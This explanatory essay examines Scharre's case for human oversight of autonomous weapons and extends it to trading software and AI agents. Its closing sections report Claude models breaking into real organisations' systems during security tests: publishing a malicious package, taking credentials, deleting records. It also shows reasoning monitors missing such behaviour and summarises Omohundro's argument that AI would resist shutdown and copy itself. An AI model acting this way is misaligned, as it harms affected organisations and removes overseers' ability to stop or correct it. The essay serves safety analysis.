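Evidence from other tasks is also discouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments with people and AI systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, and adding a person tended to worsen results when the AI alone was better than the person alone.

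Approving an attack is a decision, so these results count against Scharre's claim that the best systems combine human and machine intelligence. They weaken his argument for a fail-safe much less, because the experiments measured average performance. An operator who sometimes overrules the machine when it is right lowers the average, but may still be worth having if he prevents eighty wrong attacks on the rare occasion that it fails.

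### People make mistakes too

A common objection to Scharre is that people also kill by mistake, so militaries should use whichever system kills fewer people wrongly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example of human error from his own service. In 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. The incident also weakens Scharre's point that people make different mistakes, since several people here made the same one.

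Ramos still wants people to make the decision in close ground combat, because he thinks it requires difficult judgment and that more data will not remove the difficulty. He would have welcomed software that pointed out contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as the open ocean or structured airspace, though the Patriot's record suggests that wartime airspace is not always orderly.

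The objection has a simple break-even point. Suppose a failure causes eighty wrong attacks in the autonomous version of the drone fleet and one in the semi-autonomous version. If the probabilities of failure are p and q, the expected numbers of wrong attacks are 80p and q, and the autonomous fleet does less harm on average only if

p < q/80.

If the semi-autonomous fleet fails in one campaign in 100, the autonomous one must fail in fewer than one in 8,000. This threshold depends heavily on how many wrong attacks the operators let through. If they let through twenty, the threshold is one in 400. If they approve everything, it is one in 100, and the human in the loop provides no benefit.

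If both fleets run the same software, however, p and q are not separate. An operator who can only approve or reject the machine's proposals also cannot add a wrong target to the list. The objection is therefore strongest against people who find targets themselves, as Ramos's platoon did. An operator with only a veto errs by rejecting a real threat or taking too long to approve firing on it, which can be fatal for a ship under missile attack.

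Scharre answers the objection by arguing that the size of the worst failure matters and that militaries should distrust any estimate of its probability. Even the break-even rate would be hard to verify. By the statistical rule for error-free trials, showing that the failure rate is below one in 8,000 campaigns would take about 24,000 simulated campaigns without a failure. This seems a good reason to demand a large margin before removing the operator, but it doesn't settle the matter when keeping the operator is also dangerous. Scharre accepts that a country fighting for its existence might reasonably take bigger risks.

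### When the link fails

An operator can approve attacks only while in contact with the weapon, and enemies will try to jam the link. Scharre describes three possible settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact:

- Fail-safe: it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- Fail-dangerous: it attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
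- Fail-deadly: it may also attack new targets that it finds by itself.

With the fail-deadly setting, an enemy who jams the link turns a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one. Scharre thinks militaries can often avoid this by putting controllers in nearby aircraft and using short-range links that resist jamming. He sees a possible case for full autonomy in limited self-defence but doubts that offensive operations need it. He also rejects cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out, because malware can get in during maintenance and nobody could then retake control.

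Whether people can physically reach the weapon also matters. The supervised weapons in use when Scharre wrote were on crewed ships and vehicles or at bases, where people could disable them by hand. A remote supervisor can stop a weapon only through software, and a hacker who makes the weapon attack the wrong targets might also block the command to stop.

Jamming has already made these choices a practical matter in Ukraine. Many drones there have software that keeps them on course for a target the pilot has selected, even after the link is lost. These drones are semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that drones from the Ukrainian company Saker had attacked targets without human involvement, on a small scale. This suggests that an army under pressure will accept full autonomy, but it does not show how often such drones hit the wrong target.

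Scharre prefers human-machine teams whenever possible and says that the military necessity of autonomous weapons "must be quite high" to justify the risk, but he does not call for a ban. He also wants states to be more open about their policies and to agree on common rules. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. At the UN, governments mandated an expert group to draft elements of an agreement by consensus and report to a review conference in November 2026. They left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

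### Errors before the approval

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, thinks the debate about autonomous weapons pays too little attention to everything around the weapon. In *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), he points out that militaries use weapons as part of a larger process, and he looks for safeguards throughout it, from development and testing to the conduct of operations. He compares misplaced worries about AI to safety rules at the oil company BP that required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded three years after a new chief executive introduced such rules.

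The American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 supports Lewis. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The strike was part of an opening bombardment that US forces planned with the help of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled command and intelligence system. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not published its findings. The site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its records, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

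With more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, the campaign averaged one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. Even with more time, a reviewer who relied on the same outdated record would have had little reason to object. Approving attacks one at a time does not make errors independent when the attacks rely on a shared database, and a single wrong attack can be a catastrophe. Keating reports that Palantir has since modified Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation to the operator.

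People did catch another error in the same war. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026) revealed that a report circulating in the US military that spring said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military planes were already in the air when they called off the operation, after officials determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

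Keating sees a textbook case of automation bias, though he notes that CNN did not explain how the analyst had used the chatbot or how the error was discovered. The analyst may well have trusted the chatbot too much. But other people had time to find the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, so the case also supports having several human checks.

Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks a decision afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine makes it. Scharre's circuit breaker also depends on such checks, because a pause before the next attack limits the damage only if someone finds out what the last attack hit.

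## Does the argument apply to AI systems that are not weapons?

Scharre himself applies the argument outside the military. In *Army of None*, he describes how trading software at Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and he likens the software to a runaway gun. He likens the 2010 flash crash, which spread through the whole market, to a forest fire.

### Knight Capital

Scharre's main figures match those in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The order dates the event to 1 August 2012, a day later than the book does.

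The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so orders with that signal started the old function on the eighth server. A counter had once stopped the function when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The router therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades at about 1,500 a second.

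Scharre blames the developers for leaving out a kill switch. According to the SEC, senior staff saw huge positions building up as soon as the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the bug while the trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too.

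The average loss per trade was only about $115, so the harm per wrong action (h) in the earlier formula was small. The total loss was large because of the speed (r) and the time to correction (t). At the average rate, disconnecting the router after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million.

A runaway gun stops when its magazine is empty, but Knight's software had no equivalent automatic stop. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the router. By Scharre's figures, the software moved about $2.6 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have ended the episode almost at once. Instead, the firm relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The loss exceeded the $365 million that Scharre gives as the firm's assets, and Knight needed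 money from investors to cover it.

Knight is a good example of damage potential but a weaker example of a normal accident. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The year before, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market, and it had fixed little beyond that particular problem.

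### Writing about AI accidents

Scharre's 2016 report soon became a source for work on AI accidents in general. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) takes the theory of normal accidents from Perrow and much of the military evidence from Scharre's report, including the Patriot shootdowns and the idea of a flash war. He argues that many AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque, act fast and operate in networks. Opacity also makes it hard to learn from near misses, since operators may not recognise them.

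Maas has less faith in the operator than Scharre does, and he does not adopt Scharre's comparison of the same system with and without one. When a fast system fails, the operator may serve mainly to take the blame. Maas makes an exception for slow decisions, such as prison sentences based on an algorithm's advice, where officials have time to catch errors. He also suggests that regulators encourage variety in AI designs, which would lower N, the number of systems that share a fault.

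In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, predicts that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of the technologies it creates, and he calls keeping humans in the loop "of little and declining benefit". CNAS is Scharre's think tank, and CNAS (2018) lists him as the host of the report's launch. *Army of None* quotes earlier advice from Danzig to place humans in decision loops, so he seems to have grown more sceptical of this safeguard over time.

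Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with Danzig, points to the lack of an independent check, as in the Patriot and Minab cases. The problem affects any AI system that supplies the evidence for its own recommendations. For example, if North Korea attacked the American power grid and security software blamed Russia, an official would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering retaliation against the wrong country.

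*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, is mainly about civilian AI, but it also uses Perrow's theory to argue that accidents with advanced AI will be hard to avoid. Its remedies include a strong safety culture and the practices of high-reliability organisations, so it emphasises preventing accidents more than Scharre does.

Anthropic raised a different objection in early 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. This objection concerns the probability of failure, so it would no longer apply to a sufficiently reliable model. Scharre's objection would still apply, because nobody could stop even a very reliable model when it failed.

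### Software agents at work

Anthropic's own tests can help show how much of Scharre's model applies to AI agents, which are programs that take many steps by themselves to complete a task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic does not apply Scharre's model to these incidents, so the comparison is an interpretation.

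In Scharre's terms, humans were out of the loop. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Staff found all three on 24 July, a day after they began a search prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI, so the April activity had gone unnoticed for about three months or more. The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August at the earliest, at least six months later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything either.

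Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) helps explain the delay. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the records.

People at Knight saw the problem immediately and took 45 minutes to stop it, whereas these runs ended long before anyone knew there was a problem. The time t in the formula was at most the length of a run, so the months of delay didn't increase it, but they did harm by leaving the underlying weakness in place. If someone had found the January case promptly, the other three might not have happened.

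The argument about copied faults also applies to language-model agents, though less exactly than to drones, because a shared flaw makes the same mistake more likely in every copy but not certain. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had reached real targets, about one in 23,500. Four of the six attacked the same company, because it shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. But a language model's output is partly random, so its copies do not all behave alike. In one run, the model identified its target as real and stopped by itself. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in that run, it usually carried on with the attack.

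### No magazine to empty

An autonomous drone eventually runs out of missiles, but software has no such limit unless someone builds one in. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that could not reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others.

Software can also copy itself, but the formula treats N as fixed. According to Scharre, the Internet Worm of 1988 was only meant to map the internet. But nothing prevented it from infecting the same machine repeatedly, and it slowed many computers until they were unusable. It reached an estimated 10% of the 60,000 computers then online.

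The designers of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, were more careful. The worm did nothing on computers without the equipment it targeted, it was set to erase itself on a certain date, and each copy could spread by USB drive to only three other machines. It still infected more than 100,000 computers. Limiting each copy does little to limit the total, because if every copy infects three more, the total passes 100,000 in eleven rounds. A cap on the whole system, like the one Knight failed to connect, is much safer.

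People can sometimes undo what software has done, whereas they cannot undo a missile strike. After the flash crash, regulators and exchanges cancelled tens of thousands of trades made at absurd prices. But the damage in Anthropic's incidents was only partly reversible. One model published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. The library's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems and the model had obtained a security company's credentials. A company can change its passwords, but it cannot delete an intruder's copy of its data. Another model deleted a company's records.

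This suggests replacing Scharre's distinction between weapons and other machines with one between reversible and irreversible actions. An agent that drafts emails for someone to review has little damage potential, even if it makes thousands of errors. An agent that sends emails, moves money or changes live databases has much more, and waiting for a person's approval is most likely to be worth the delay for those steps.

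### Failure or a different goal?

The 2016 model assumes a system that does its job under most conditions and occasionally fails. But a system could also do harm by competently pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend. Scharre considers this possibility in chapter 15 of *Army of None*, where he writes that an AI could be dangerous even without general intelligence if it is able to do harm, its goals differ from what people intend, and it does not respond to correction. One of his examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing, so that it never lost.

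He also reports an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being turned off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. For the same reason, it might copy itself to other machines. If Omohundro is right, the formula is wrong to treat the time to correction as depending only on people and equipment. Unlike a runaway gun, which does nothing to protect its ammunition belt, a system that resists correction can lengthen that time itself.

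Scharre was interested in this danger but not very worried about it. He wrote in the book that he did not lose sleep over Frankenstein's monster or its modern equivalents. In a 2019 essay for Foreign Affairs, he said there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real danger was countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI. He wrote this years before AI agents could work alone for more than a day.

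Anthropic's incidents fall somewhere between a malfunction and a rebellion. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Even with complete records, it needed weeks to decide what kind of failure had occurred. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning the fit between their behaviour and what people intend. By September it had changed its mind and attributed them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements of their beliefs.

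In one of its experiments, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, near points where it had taken harmful actions, and inserted a reminder to leave outside systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. An instruction to stop is therefore much less dependable than a switch. People who control the computers can still end the program, as long as it has not spread to machines they do not control.

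Danzig's worry about independent checks also applies to automated supervisors. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. This is a common-mode failure, in which the same false assumption causes both the agent and its safeguard to fail. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour in tests. For fast software, an automatic stop is closer to a stock exchange's circuit breaker than a person watching a screen is, though it is also software and can have faults.
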